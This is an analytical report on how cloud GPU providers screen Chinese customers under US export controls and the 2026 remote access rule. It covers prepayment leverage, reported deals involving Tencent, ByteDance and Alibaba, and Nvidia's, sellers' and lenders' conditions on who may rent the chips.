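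The law can help a provider that depends on a few large tenants. Even OpenAI's contract lets CoreWeave suspend service if a regulator makes a binding demand. A provider afraid of offending its main tenant could comply with an official order and tell the tenant it had no choice. It would have more trouble acting on its own suspicions, which customer screening often requires.

Dependence on a few large tenants can affect screening at hyperscalers too. Oracle borrows heavily to build data centers for OpenAI, and may find it harder than Microsoft to refuse a major tenant. A neocloud with little debt and many customers could be stricter than either.

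### How prepayments shift bargaining power

Customers increasingly pay neoclouds in advance, which gives neoclouds money to buy the chips and makes some customers their lenders as well as their tenants.

In CoreWeave's third quarter of 2026, customer advances came to $2.127 billion by Global Data Center Hub's count, more than the company's operating cash flow of $1.975 billion. The $2.127 billion is the increase in deferred revenue, which is money a company has billed for services it has yet to provide. It may overstate the cash received from advances, because CoreWeave records deferred revenue when it invoices in advance and some customers may not have paid yet. The amount customers owed CoreWeave also rose by $1.741 billion that quarter. The increase may also understate the cash received, because it leaves out new prepayments that replaced older ones as CoreWeave delivered the service.

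The next payments should be much larger. CoreWeave expects about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits over three months, nearly twice the fourth-quarter revenue its forecast implies. More than $3 billion of this is for equipment that is already running. *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive said prepayments and hardware partners such as Nvidia would cover most of its capital needs in 2027. Nebius expects more than $9 billion in advance payments in 2026, according to Webull, although its revenue for the first nine months was $1.96 billion.

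Offering to prepay strengthens a customer's bargaining position before signing. CoreWeave pays an average of 7.9% interest on its debt, so a customer that pays $1 billion one year early saves CoreWeave about $79 million. The customer can ask for something in return, such as a lower price, fewer inspections or tighter limits on suspension. The provider may find it easier to give up a right to inspect than to offer a discount, because giving up the right costs no money at signing.

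A customer that has paid in advance has more to lose from a dispute. CoreWeave generally gives refunds only if it commits a material breach and fails to fix it, or becomes bankrupt or insolvent. A customer that has paid for a year therefore can't easily leave after a month to avoid awkward questions. If the contract lets the provider suspend the customer for refusing to answer, the provider has strong leverage. But if the provider suspends the customer without a clear right to, the suspension could be a breach, and the provider might have to refund money it has already spent on GPUs.

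Orchard Vector, the fictional Singapore company whose ultimate parent has its head office in Hangzhou, shows how this could work. It rents 2,000 H100s in Malaysia for a year at $3 per GPU-hour, a total of about $52.6 million, and pays half in advance. After two months the provider, which has no license, finds out about the parent. By then the provider has delivered $8.8 million of service and still owes $17.5 million of service that Orchard Vector has already paid for.

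If Orchard Vector had falsely stated in the contract that it had no Chinese parent, the provider would have good grounds to stop the service and perhaps to keep the money. But under terms like AWS's or CoreWeave's, which don't require customers to disclose ordinary foreign parents, Orchard Vector could have signed without lying. The provider could probably still stop the service to avoid breaking the law, but it might have to return $17.5 million that it no longer has, which would cost much more than asking about the parent before accepting the deposit.

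## Which providers have served Chinese customers, and which have refused

In the Orchard Vector example, the provider finds out about the Chinese parent too late, but in most of the real deals reporters have uncovered, the provider almost certainly knew about the parent. The customers belonged to ByteDance, Tencent or Alibaba, which are among China's largest internet companies, and some of the contracts were worth billions of dollars. These deals are therefore better evidence of whom providers were willing to serve than of how well they trace ownership.

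A rental to a Chinese customer can be illegal, contested or routine. A US provider breaks the law if, for example, it rents to a company under Treasury sanctions or knowingly supports a Chinese military-intelligence agency. A rental is contested if it is lawful but some providers decline it, usually because it would let a Chinese company use chips it isn't allowed to buy. Routine rentals, such as a Chinese clothing retailer running its European website on AWS, seem to draw no objections.

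Most of the deals reported before November 2026 were contested. Many would now need a license, because the remote access rule covers data centers abroad that give restricted-country customers more than 12 million TPP. That rule didn't exist in 2024, so a provider that signed such a deal then did not break it. But if BIS is right, some of the chip shipments behind these deals already needed licenses.

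### Offers and refusals in 2024

In 2024, The Information reported that ByteDance was renting Nvidia's best chips from Oracle, citing two people who knew about the arrangement. It described the deal as one way for Chinese companies to use, inside the US, chips they could not import. China Telecom, a state-owned phone company, had sought a similar deal with other cloud providers. Alibaba and Tencent had talked to Nvidia about getting chips for data centers they would run themselves in the US. Such rentals would probably still need no license, since the remote access rule seems to cover only chips outside the US.

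Two smaller US cloud companies declined to rent H100s to Chinese customers because it "seemed to go against the spirit" of the US restrictions, according to TweakTown's *Loophole*, which summarizes The Information's reporting. The article doesn't name either company.

The Information reported in a separate article that Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure were meanwhile offering Chinese companies, including AI startups, access to Nvidia chips in data centers outside China. It added that many smaller clouds in the US, Europe and Asia were also open to Chinese customers.

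The only refusals in this evidence came from small companies, while Google and Microsoft, which have far larger compliance departments, were offering to serve Chinese customers. The evidence therefore doesn't support simply ranking hyperscalers above neoclouds on screening. Google's and Microsoft's lawyers may have studied the rules and correctly concluded that the business was legal.

The opposite ranking would be just as hard to defend, because many small clouds accepted Chinese customers and only two are known to have refused. Those two may also have had reasons other than principle. H100s were scarce at the time, so a small cloud that declined one customer could expect to find another quickly. Either company may have worried about its supply of chips from Nvidia, or about whether a foreign customer would pay. People who tell a reporter about their own company's refusal also have a reason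 to make it sound principled.

Google and Microsoft were in a different commercial position because they already sold ordinary cloud services to Chinese companies expanding abroad. Refusing to rent GPUs to those companies would have meant treating them differently from other customers. Both providers offered GPUs to Chinese customers, but neither has published how many, if any, those customers rented.

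### Chinese institutions that named AWS and Azure

In August 2024, Reuters reviewed more than 50 public purchasing documents from Chinese institutions and found at least 11 institutions that had sought restricted US technology or cloud services. Four of them named AWS as the provider, although they bought through Chinese intermediaries.

Shenzhen University spent 200,000 yuan, about $28,000, on an AWS account that gave it access to A100 and H100 chips. Zhejiang Lab, a research institute, planned a purchase of similar size but told Reuters that it had not gone ahead. Sichuan University bought access to OpenAI's models on Azure through a local company. That was a managed AI service, so the university never controlled a GPU. AWS told Reuters that it complies with US trade law inside and outside China.

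These purchases were small. At $3 per GPU-hour, considerably less than AWS charged in 2024, $28,000 pays for one eight-GPU server for about seven weeks. A provider that only looks closely at large orders would not have examined the university's account. AWS may not have known about the university, because its customer was the intermediary. It could probably tell that the intermediary was Chinese, but there was no general ban on serving Chinese customers.

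The documents are more reliable than anonymous sources in that other people could read them and check what Reuters wrote. But a tender shows what an institution wanted to buy, which it may never receive. Institutions are also more likely to name a famous cloud than a small one, so a search like this will tend to find AWS and Azure even if neoclouds serve more Chinese users.

### Why Oracle gave up Tencent

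Oracle later agreed to a much larger deal with a Chinese customer, this time abroad. In October 2026, *Tencent leases 100,000 Oracle AI chips abroad in a $7bn deal* (Dina, 2026) reported, citing the Financial Times, that Tencent would rent about 100,000 advanced chips for an estimated $7 billion. The five-year lease covered several data centers in Southeast Asia.

A month later, Oracle had cancelled the lease. *Oracle cancels $7B Tencent AI chip lease under US pressure, FT reports* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a Financial Times report that US officials had raised concerns with the company. Officials from Guangdong, Tencent's home province, had also visited Tencent and urged it to use Chinese-made chips, so pressure from Beijing may have contributed. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and Oracle, Tencent and the White House did not respond to Reuters' questions.

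If the account is right, Oracle knew who its customer was and gave it up because the US government objected to the contract. The contract was apparently lawful. The remote access rule was still about two weeks from publication, and nobody had found a hidden owner or a false statement.

Under the contract Oracle lost, Tencent would have paid about 30%, or $2.1 billion, in advance. Oracle was borrowing at up to 8.65% to build data centers, and at that rate, having $2.1 billion a year early would be worth about $180 million. Even a provider with heavy debts can therefore turn away a major tenant, at least when its government asks it to.

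Informal pressure like this probably works better on Oracle than on a regional provider in Malaysia, because Oracle is American, sells to the US government and needs its goodwill in many other matters. Those reasons apply equally to Microsoft and, to a lesser extent, to CoreWeave, so a company's home country and size may affect its response more than whether it is a neocloud.

### Nscale's largest customer

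Nscale, a London-based neocloud, got about $24 million of its $33 million in 2025 sales from Spring, a ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore, according to reports collected in *ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer before its IPO* (Dina, 2026). Spring rented Nvidia chips at Nscale's data center in Glomfjord, Norway, where a $105 million loan had financed 2,304 B200s. The Financial Times, which linked Spring to ByteDance, reported that the arrangement was legal.

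In the prospectus for its planned New York stock market listing, Nscale warns investors that it relies on a few customers, but it doesn't name ByteDance. The loan agreement, which Nscale filed as a supporting document, names Spring but not ByteDance. To find out who the customer was, an investor would have had to trace the ownership of Spring, a little-known Singapore company, much as a provider does when it screens customers.

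This is not evidence that Nscale screened Spring badly, because a company can know exactly who its customer is and prefer not to tell investors. *Nscale Must Ask Washington for a Licence to Keep Renting Nvidia GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the lender required Nscale to monitor how Spring used the chips.

Nscale has since agreed to more Chinese business. EconoTimes' *Nscale Signs About $3 Billion in Compute-Leasing Agreements* (2026) describes deals at different stages with Tencent, ByteDance and other Chinese companies. Tencent plans to use about 6,000 GB300 chips (B300s in 72-chip racks) in Indonesia, and ByteDance is leasing capacity in Iceland and Norway. Nscale also discussed a deal with Alibaba but doesn't seem to have completed one. The details come from unnamed sources cited by the Financial Times, and AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms*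 (2026) labels the story a rumor.

Under the remote access rule, Nscale has until February 17, 2027, to get a license for its Norwegian site, where it was already serving ByteDance. Faisal reports that Nscale will have to apply for one and that it declined to comment because of restrictions on companies about to list their shares. The Indonesian chips would need a license before Tencent could start using them. Because Nscale is British, its supplier would also need a license to send the chips to Indonesia.

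Losing ByteDance would hurt Nscale less than it would have in 2025. Nscale's largest customer, which it again did not name, still provided 52% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, or about $73 million. But Nscale expects that customer's share to fall below 20% for the year as its contracts with Microsoft and Anthropic grow. Anthropic's commitment alone is about 15 times as large as all the reported Chinese deals combined.

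### Regional providers with one large Chinese tenant

Alibaba and ByteDance moved some of the training of their newest models to Southeast Asia in 2025, according to a Financial Times report that TechSpot summarizes. The move sped up after April, when the US tightened controls on the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China. The Chinese companies mostly leased computing from foreign operators that owned the chips. DeepSeek was an exception and kept training in China, because it had bought enough Nvidia chips before the restrictions.

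Malaysia's Aolani Cloud arranged a cluster worth more than $2.5 billion for ByteDance, though it had previously operated only about $100 million of hardware. TechRepublic's *ByteDance's $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls* (2026), citing Tom's Hardware, puts the cluster at about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in 500 racks. Nvidia said in March 2026 that it had no objection and that the deal was consistent with the export controls.

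The cluster has about 120 times the computing power that the remote access rule now allows without a license. Nvidia rates each B200 in these racks at about 5,000 trillion eight-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 40,000 per chip and 1.44 billion for all 36,000. Aolani could give ByteDance access to at most four of the 500 racks without a license.

Aolani could easily identify ByteDance, but would have found it harder to turn down a customer that was about to make it 25 times larger. The deal was legal and Nvidia approved of it, so Aolani had no obvious reason to refuse.

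In November 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported a smaller deal in Indonesia. The phone company Indosat had bought 32 racks, with about 2,300 Blackwell chips, for a data center in Jakarta. The chips were for INF Tech, a Shanghai startup that develops AI for finance and scientific research. INF Tech said that it did no military research and complied with US export controls. Indosat needed to find out more about its customer than Aolani did, because INF Tech is less well known and its name alone doesn't show whether it has links to the military.

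The following month, the Financial Times reported that Tencent was the main user of about 15,000 Blackwell chips at Datasection, a Japanese marketing-data company that had moved into cloud computing. The chips were for sites in Osaka and Sydney, under contracts worth more than $1.2 billion. Tencent had access through another Japanese company, which was Datasection's direct customer, so a provider that checked only the company signing the contract would not have found Tencent. The remote access rule now also covers this kind of indirect access.

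Neither the INF Tech deal nor the Datasection deal seems to have led to a public finding that anyone broke the law.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is under criminal investigation. The Commerce Department began looking into it in 2024 after noticing signs that advanced chips might be going to China illegally, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). In May 2025, investigators asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed. The next month, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and US agents visited the company with Singaporean police. They also interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice Department later took over the case.

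Singapore's police found too little evidence that Huang had committed offenses related to suspected false declarations about server purchases, but they warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role at Megaspeed. Singapore has barred her from returning. The warning is relevant to screening because sellers and providers often have to rely on a company's own managers to tell them who controls it. Investigations into Megaspeed and six other people continue. Megaspeed says that its business is legitimate and lawful and that Huang left in August 2025.

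In November 2026, BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List, citing a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that BIS did not say any diversion had taken place. The companies now need a license for anything covered by US export controls, and BIS will normally refuse it.

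#### The Alibaba contracts

One of the other six companies was a customer. Apex Enterprise Solutions, which Alibaba owns, appears repeatedly in internal Megaspeed records that Reuters obtained. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) carries Reuters' account of 110 entries from 2024 and 2025, totaling about $13.3 billion. That total overstates the business because it includes loans, refundable deposits and overlapping transactions.

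Some of the entries match closely. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary ordered 2,248 servers with H200 chips for $547 million, and a separate agreement with Apex covers 2,248 "computing modules". In July 2025, the subsidiary also ordered 249 modules with GB300 chips for $804 million. Under another agreement, Apex would get an additional 44,820 petaflops of computing capacity (one petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second). That is exactly 180 petaflops for each of the 249 modules, which is Nvidia's rating for a 72-chip GB300 rack doing 16-bit arithmetic. Megaspeed therefore seems to have ordered at least some of its hardware specifically for Alibaba.

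Alibaba may also have paid for much of the hardware in advance. Two entries from March 2025 list refundable deposits from Apex, $2.12 billion for 615 modules and $1.52 billion for 440 systems, or about $3.45 million per unit. The GB300 modules cost Megaspeed about $3.2 million each, or $3.8 million with additional components. If Apex's deposits were for similar racks, they would have covered most of the price.

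If the server maker knew about Alibaba, these matches could support BIS's argument that some shipments already needed licenses before the remote access rule. But evidence that chips in Malaysia were rented to Alibaba doesn't prove that chips were smuggled into China. Reuters could not establish which orders the companies fulfilled, who used all the equipment or whether anyone obtained the necessary licenses.

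The order for GB300 modules is also dated a month after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. The seller was Aivres, a Californian company with ownership links to Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the Entity List. Aivres itself is not on the list. It also supplied Indosat's racks for INF Tech, according to the Wall Street Journal, and equipment for Nscale's site in Norway, according to the Financial Times.

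The case also shows that the result of a list check can change within weeks. A provider that checked Apex's name against the Entity List in early November would have found no match, even though Alibaba's ownership was publicly known. By the end of the month, the same check would have found one.

### What BIS examined in August 2026

By August 2026, BIS's enforcement staff were reviewing how Chinese AI companies gained access to Nvidia chips abroad. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes a Bloomberg report that the staff were making two lists of countries. One list covered countries with black markets that move restricted chips into China. The other covered countries where Chinese companies used the chips remotely, which was generally legal.

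The review followed the release of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI that scored nearly as high on benchmarks as the latest American models. A White House official accused Moonshot of obtaining Nvidia's best chips illegally and of using such chips through an unnamed party in Thailand. If the first accusation is true, someone committed a crime, but the second could describe an ordinary cloud rental. The official had not coordinated the statement with the Commerce Department, which began its review a few days later.

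US policy in August 2026 was inconsistent. The department had shelved a draft rule to restrict chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand, and Trump had allowed sales of H200s to China itself. A Chinese company could, with a license, buy an H200 and use it in China, so a provider trying to follow the spirit of the controls might reasonably have asked why it should refuse to rent the company one in Malaysia.

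The remote access rule arrived three months later and imposed new restrictions on both countries. The review may have influenced the rule, although BIS did not write it. BIS has not published either list.

### What the known deals can show

The table compares the larger deals with the rule's threshold. It combines all the sites in a deal, so the multiple for any one data center could be smaller.

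| Provider and location | Customer | Chips | Multiple of 12 million TPP | Last reported status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle, Southeast Asia | Tencent | About 100,000 of unknown type | 132 if they were H100s | Cancelled by November 2026 |
| Aolani, Malaysia | ByteDance | 36,000 B200s | 120 | Planned in March 2026 |
| Megaspeed, probably Malaysia | Alibaba | 17,928 GB300s | 90 | Ordered in July 2025; delivery unconfirmed |
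| Datasection, Japan and Australia | Tencent | About 15,000 Blackwell chips | 45 | Under contract in December 2025 |
| Nscale, Indonesia | Tencent | About 6,000 GB300s | 30 | Planned in December 2026 |
| Indosat, Indonesia | INF Tech | About 2,300 Blackwell chips | 8 | Bought by November 2025 |
| Nscale, Norway | ByteDance | 2,304 B200s | 7 | Needs a license to continue |

Hyperscalers may still serve Chinese companies, even though none appears in the table. ByteDance's $24 million was 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025, so it attracted attention as soon as Nscale tried to list its shares. The same amount would be about 0.01% of AWS's current annual revenue, so AWS would have no reason to tell investors about it, and reporters would be unlikely to find it in the accounts. Deals at small providers are also bigger news, because they can transform the company.

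The largest US providers have published little about their policies on Chinese customers. The standard terms of AWS, CoreWeave and Crusoe don't make clear whether a company with a Chinese parent can rent advanced GPUs outside China. AWS told Reuters that it follows US trade law, but before November 2026 a provider could truthfully have said this whether it accepted ByteDance or refused it.

In September 2025, Anthropic, which sells access to AI models rather than GPUs, announced that it would no longer serve companies more than 50% owned by companies headquartered in places such as China, wherever the customer operates. A cloud company could make its policy clearer by publishing a similar rule for its GPUs, and outsiders could then look for violations.

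Refusals are much harder to find than deals. A refusal produces no contract, loan or entry in the provider's accounts, and neither side has much reason to talk about it. Suppose ten Chinese companies ask a hyperscaler for GPUs and it turns away nine, while a neocloud receives one request and accepts it. Reporters could find one deal at each, and the two would look equally willing to serve Chinese customers. A proper comparison would require knowing how many Chinese companies applied to each provider and how many it rejected.

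The new rule will make refusals even harder to interpret. Stan (2026) reports in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* that some of Nvidia's sellers have told neoclouds they won't supply GPUs if any of the capacity goes to Chinese companies. A neocloud that turns away a Chinese customer may now be following its own policy, the law or its supplier's terms. Providers can also lose Chinese customers without refusing them. Faisal reports that Moonshot cancelled a $150 million rental of Nvidia chips in Indonesia after the rule came out.

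## Customer checks demanded by Nvidia, its sellers and lenders

A chip supplier can influence who rents its chips when it has more orders than it can fill. If a neocloud wants 2,000 B300s, Nvidia can require it to accept conditions about its customers before supplying them. The neocloud can refuse but may struggle to get the chips elsewhere. In late November 2026, new B300 orders took 26 to 40 weeks to arrive, according to supply-chain sources cited in The Next Web's *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* (2026).

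This power depends on the GPU shortage. Early in 2026, on-demand rental capacity was sold out for every type of GPU, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). But The Information's *Unpacking the Mystery of Getting Chip Allocation From Nvidia* mentions growing questions about a possible glut in 2027. In a glut, a neocloud could more easily reject a condition it disliked, though the remote access rule would still give Nvidia a legal reason to ask about the users.

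### Checks before November 2026

Nvidia has asked about its customers' customers for years. By July 2023, it was asking small cloud providers for their customers' names, according to Sumability's news summary *In an Unusual Move, Nvidia Wants to Know Its Customers’ Customers* (2023).

By July 2026, Nvidia was also removing buyers. The Financial Times reported that it had stepped up checks in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan and drawn up a list of approved customers. More than half of its previous customers, particularly neoclouds, failed the first review, according to The Standard's *Nvidia halves Asia buyer list in China chip crackdown FT reports*. They could reapply after making changes. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia* reports that inspectors visited sites and Nvidia contacted end users to check that the business was genuine. Most providers seem to check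 their own customers less thoroughly.

### Three demands in one month

On November 3, the Financial Times, citing five people familiar with the matter, reported that Nvidia had told cloud providers to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese companies. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports*, adds that the limit applies only to new contracts and that Nvidia's sales staff and regional teams passed it on verbally. Nvidia had given these instructions over the preceding months, so it set the limit before BIS announced the remote access rule.

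Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the limit to the news agency AFP. It said that America could not win the AI race unless its AI infrastructure "wins worldwide", which sounds more like an argument against the limit. According to Radar Digital's *Nvidia limits data center business with China to 49%* (2026), it is uncertain whether the limit is mandatory.

The second demand came from companies that sell Nvidia's chips. On November 26, a week after the remote access rule took effect, CNBC cited two sources in reporting that sellers would not supply neoclouds if any of the resulting capacity went to Chinese companies. Stan notes that Nvidia did not immediately respond. The sellers may have acted on their own, because the rule's license requirement applies to whoever ships the chips. A distributor that doesn't trust its buyers' answers can lower its legal risk by refusing all Chinese business.

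Nvidia told server makers, including Dell and Supermicro, to suspend shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, according to *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia* (Morales, 2026). The suspension is based on destination, so it also affects providers with no Chinese customers.

The third demand is for customer lists. The Information found that neoclouds must now name their customers, and say how much capacity each one needs, before Nvidia allocates any chips (Faisal, 2026, *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*). Nvidia can also take chips back if the data center they were meant for falls behind schedule. Nvidia declined to comment and has not published the requirements.

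Faisal presents the lists as a response to export controls, but Nvidia could be worried about a glut and want to know whether neoclouds have real customers for the chips they order. Taking chips back from a data center that is behind schedule also has nothing to do with China. Nvidia may therefore be checking demand at least as much as it is screening users, though it learns the customers' names in either case.

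### How the conditions compare

Suppose a provider in Japan has 10,000 H100s at one site and rents 3,000 of them to Chinese companies. It wants to buy more chips and rent them out in the same proportions. It meets Nvidia's limit, because 70% of its business is non-Chinese, but fails the sellers' condition. The customer-list requirement has no known threshold, so the provider would hand over the names and Nvidia would decide whether they were acceptable.

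The table adds two smaller providers and compares the conditions with the legal threshold, which 758 H100s exceed.

| H100s at a site abroad | Rented to Chinese companies | Needs a license under the threshold? | Meets Nvidia's 51% limit? | Meets the sellers' condition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3,000 (30%) | Yes | Yes | No |
| 1,000 | 600 (60%) | No | No | No |
| 1,000 | 8 (0.8%) | No | Yes | No |

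Nvidia's limit does not reliably show whether a provider is under the legal threshold. The largest provider meets the limit but exceeds the threshold about four times over. Another provider, with 600 chips rented to Chinese customers, is under the threshold but fails Nvidia's limit. The sellers' condition rules out far more than the law does, including a single eight-chip server.

It is also unclear what a provider should measure to apply the limit. Stan first describes it as a share of services sold and later as a share of GPUs rented out. Suppose 55% of a provider's GPUs are older models that it rents to Chinese companies for $2 an hour, and it rents the rest to other customers for $3. Chinese customers would account for more than half of its GPUs but only 45% of its revenue.

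It is also unclear which customers count as Chinese. Marlow Speech, the fictional startup with a parent in Shenzhen, is a Delaware company. If its provider never traced the ownership, a customer list would show an apparently American startup that needs 64 GPUs, and Nvidia would have to find the parent on its own.

If the condition covers only the new chips, a provider might satisfy the sellers by reserving those chips for other companies and keeping its Chinese customers on older hardware. Both sets of chips would still count under the remote access rule if they were in the same data center.

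### Why neoclouds have less room to refuse

Activant Capital's *Neoclouds and the New Economics of AI Compute* (2026) notes that hyperscalers are developing alternatives to Nvidia's hardware. Google has its TPUs, Amazon has Trainium and Microsoft has Maia. Most neoclouds have no chips of their own and built their businesses around Nvidia's. They could buy from AMD, but many customers want Nvidia's chips because their software already runs on them. A hyperscaler can avoid Nvidia's conditions by using its own chips, but US export controls apply to its advanced chips as well as Nvidia's.

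A limit on the share of business that comes from Chinese companies is also much easier for a hyperscaler to meet. If AWS rented 100,000 GPUs to Chinese companies at $3 an hour, it would earn about $2.6 billion a year from them, or roughly 1.5% of its revenue. A regional provider could exceed the limit with one medium-sized Chinese customer. AWS's advantage would be smaller if Nvidia counted only GPU rentals, but AWS would still have far more non-Chinese customers to offset the Chinese ones.

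#### Nvidia's money

Nvidia also invests in neoclouds, buys their services and guarantees their revenue. It has more than $170 billion at stake in them, according to The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds*, which compares its role to a central bank's. In 2025, Nvidia agreed to rent 18,000 of its own chips from Lambda for $1.5 billion. The deal made Nvidia the biggest customer of Lambda, according to Mascarenhas and Gardizy's *Nvidia to Pay $1.5 Billion to Rent Back Its Own Chips*.

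Nvidia's revenue guarantees work like insurance. Nvidia promises a neocloud a minimum income from its GPUs and takes a share of whatever the neocloud earns above that, according to *How to Price a GPU Loan* (2026) by the research firm SemiAnalysis. For example, if Nvidia guarantees $2 an hour for each of 10,000 GPUs and the neocloud finds no customers, Nvidia pays it about $175 million a year. If the neocloud rents out all the GPUs at $3 an hour, it earns about $263 million a year and gives Nvidia part of the extra $88 million.

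A guarantee like this could improve screening, because a neocloud that can count on $175 million can more easily turn away a doubtful customer than one whose loan depends on that customer. But the guarantee also gives Nvidia a financial interest in who rents the chips, and so a reason to want a say in the choice.

Accounts differ on how much say Nvidia has over a neocloud's customers. According to SemiAnalysis, a neocloud with a guarantee is free to rent to other customers. But in August 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia had told some providers in its partnership program to lease only to customers it approved. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash* relays the report that some partners resented this and that Nvidia put some deals on hold, partly over internal worries about antitrust scrutiny. Nvidia replied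 that the program was still in place and continued to evolve, which doesn't settle whether it had tried to approve customers.

By November, Nvidia had disclosed up to $32 billion in potential purchase commitments to neoclouds. Faisal reports that these take effect only if the neocloud secures financing, installs the equipment and gets Nvidia's approval. A neocloud waiting for that approval would have little reason to object to Nvidia's checks on its customers.

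### Do hyperscalers face the same demands?

Nvidia's 51% limit may apply to hyperscalers, at least formally. InternetUA's *Nvidia зобов'язала дата-центри продавати щонайменше 51% послуг не китайським клієнтам* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the Financial Times report, describes the limit as covering Nvidia's customers worldwide. But Stan and Faisal mention only neoclouds when they describe the sellers' refusals and the demand for customer lists.

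A hyperscaler would have good reasons to resist giving Nvidia a list of its customers, and more power than a neocloud to do so. It buys enormous numbers of chips, and it competes with Nvidia by designing its own. The names of its largest AI customers would show Nvidia whom to approach.

The lists can also omit a hyperscaler's users. If an Azure customer with a Chinese parent used CoreWeave's servers, CoreWeave could truthfully list Microsoft as its customer and still break a seller's condition without finding out.

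### What lenders want to know about tenants

Lenders care about a neocloud's tenants because the tenants' payments repay the loans. Many young cloud companies have weak credit ratings or none, according to The State of AI, an industry website, so lenders look for a reliable tenant or a guarantee from Nvidia. When CoreWeave borrowed $2.6 billion in July 2025 to pay for equipment for its OpenAI contract, its lenders had to judge OpenAI as well as CoreWeave.

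Lenders' checks favor tenants that can pay, whatever their nationality. The lender behind Nscale's Norwegian site, for example, required monitoring of the ByteDance subsidiary there but did not exclude it. Other lenders may be stricter.

The remote access rule gives lenders a new reason to ask who owns a borrower's customers. If BIS refuses Nscale a license to keep serving ByteDance, Nscale could lose the rent and still owe the debt. A cautious lender might require a license before it pays out a loan, or bar the borrower from taking restricted-country customers above the threshold.

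A lender's requirement for customer checks could last longer than a chip seller's. Once a seller has delivered the chips, its main remaining threat is to refuse the next order, whereas a loan agreement can require reports for years and let the lender demand early repayment. But a lender wants to be repaid, so it may prefer to waive the requirement if enforcing it would bankrupt the borrower.

### Chips for resale and cheaper rentals

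Within about a week of the rule taking effect, sellers were offering thousands of B300s that had been meant for data centers serving Chinese companies. The Next Web's *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (2026) relays this from CNBC, which spoke to three people. One of them, Jack Duhamel, president of the GPU marketplace GPU Mart, said a seller had given the rule as its reason for selling.

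Data centers in Asia were meanwhile looking for American tenants. Ronit Jain, chief executive of the startup Liquid Compute, told Bloomberg that neoclouds that had been selling to Tencent and other Chinese companies were trying to rent their spare capacity to US customers. According to his company's index, the rent for a B300 fell 7%, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on November 24, but was still 58% higher than the $4.55 charged a year earlier.

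Both men run businesses that profit from trades in GPU capacity. The resale offers and lower rents also don't show how much the suppliers' conditions contributed, because the legal rule alone would have made many of these chips harder to rent to Chinese companies.

Share prices are harder still to interpret. Nebius's shares fell 26.7% and CoreWeave's 19.9% between November 13 and the end of the month, Faisal reports. But CoreWeave operates mainly in the US and Europe, and investors were already worried about neoclouds' debts in October, according to The Information's *Neocloud Shakeout Looms, and Nvidia Has a Lot to Lose*.

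Regional providers in Southeast Asia probably have the most to lose. According to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026), the suspension of shipments is likely to slow data center construction there because Chinese internet companies have driven much of it. Even before the rule, a Singapore company told the Financial Times that providers outside the US struggle to find enough non-Chinese customers to meet the 51% limit. It said strict enforcement would "definitely hurt business", a remark that Udinmwen's *Nvidia reportedly tells data center customers to trim exposure* (2026) also quotes.

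The conditions could also encourage smuggling, because owners who can no longer rent chips to Chinese companies may be more tempted to sell them to smugglers. Nobody could then switch the chips off. In October, a B300 system that cost about $600,000 on the international market sold for about $2.8 million in China, according to Sputnik's *媒体：英伟达要求数据中心客户减少对华业务* (2026), a Russian state agency's summary of the Financial Times report. Judging by the $600,000 price, the system was probably an eight-chip server. Renting one out at $7.19 per GPU-hour would bring in about $500,000 a year before costs, so the $2.2 million price gap equals more than four years' rent.

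### Should Nvidia do the screening?

Nvidia can do some of these checks better than the government. BIS has had very few staff in Southeast Asia, while Nvidia has sales teams there, can send inspectors and can refuse the next order without going to court. A demand from Nvidia also gives a neocloud an excuse to question a tenant it is afraid to offend.

With lists from many neoclouds, Nvidia could also notice a customer that splits its orders between providers. Heim and Egan proposed comparing customer lists for the same purpose, but their method would reveal only the matches, whereas Nvidia receives every name on the lists.

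Neoclouds have reason to worry about that, because Nvidia owns stakes in some of their competitors and runs its own cloud service. It could use the lists to favor the neoclouds it has invested in, or to offer promising startups a better deal elsewhere. In 2023, its requests for names already raised questions about whether it would favor certain AI startups. This doesn't show that Nvidia has misused a list, but a neocloud whose order it turns down can't tell whether the reason was export compliance or Nvidia's own interests.

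This is harder to judge because the standards are unpublished. The Next Web's *Nvidia builds a white list* points out that an honest operator in Malaysia or Singapore might lose its place on the approved list because of a shareholder it can't easily explain, and would have to reapply without knowing the criteria. The criteria also seem to have changed quickly. Aolani, the Malaysian company that planned a $2.5 billion cluster for ByteDance, was a "Tier-1" customer with priority access to chips, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Blackwell B200 Chips Are Reportedly Accessible to China’s ByteDance*. A new contract for a cluster like that would almost certainly fail the 51% limit.

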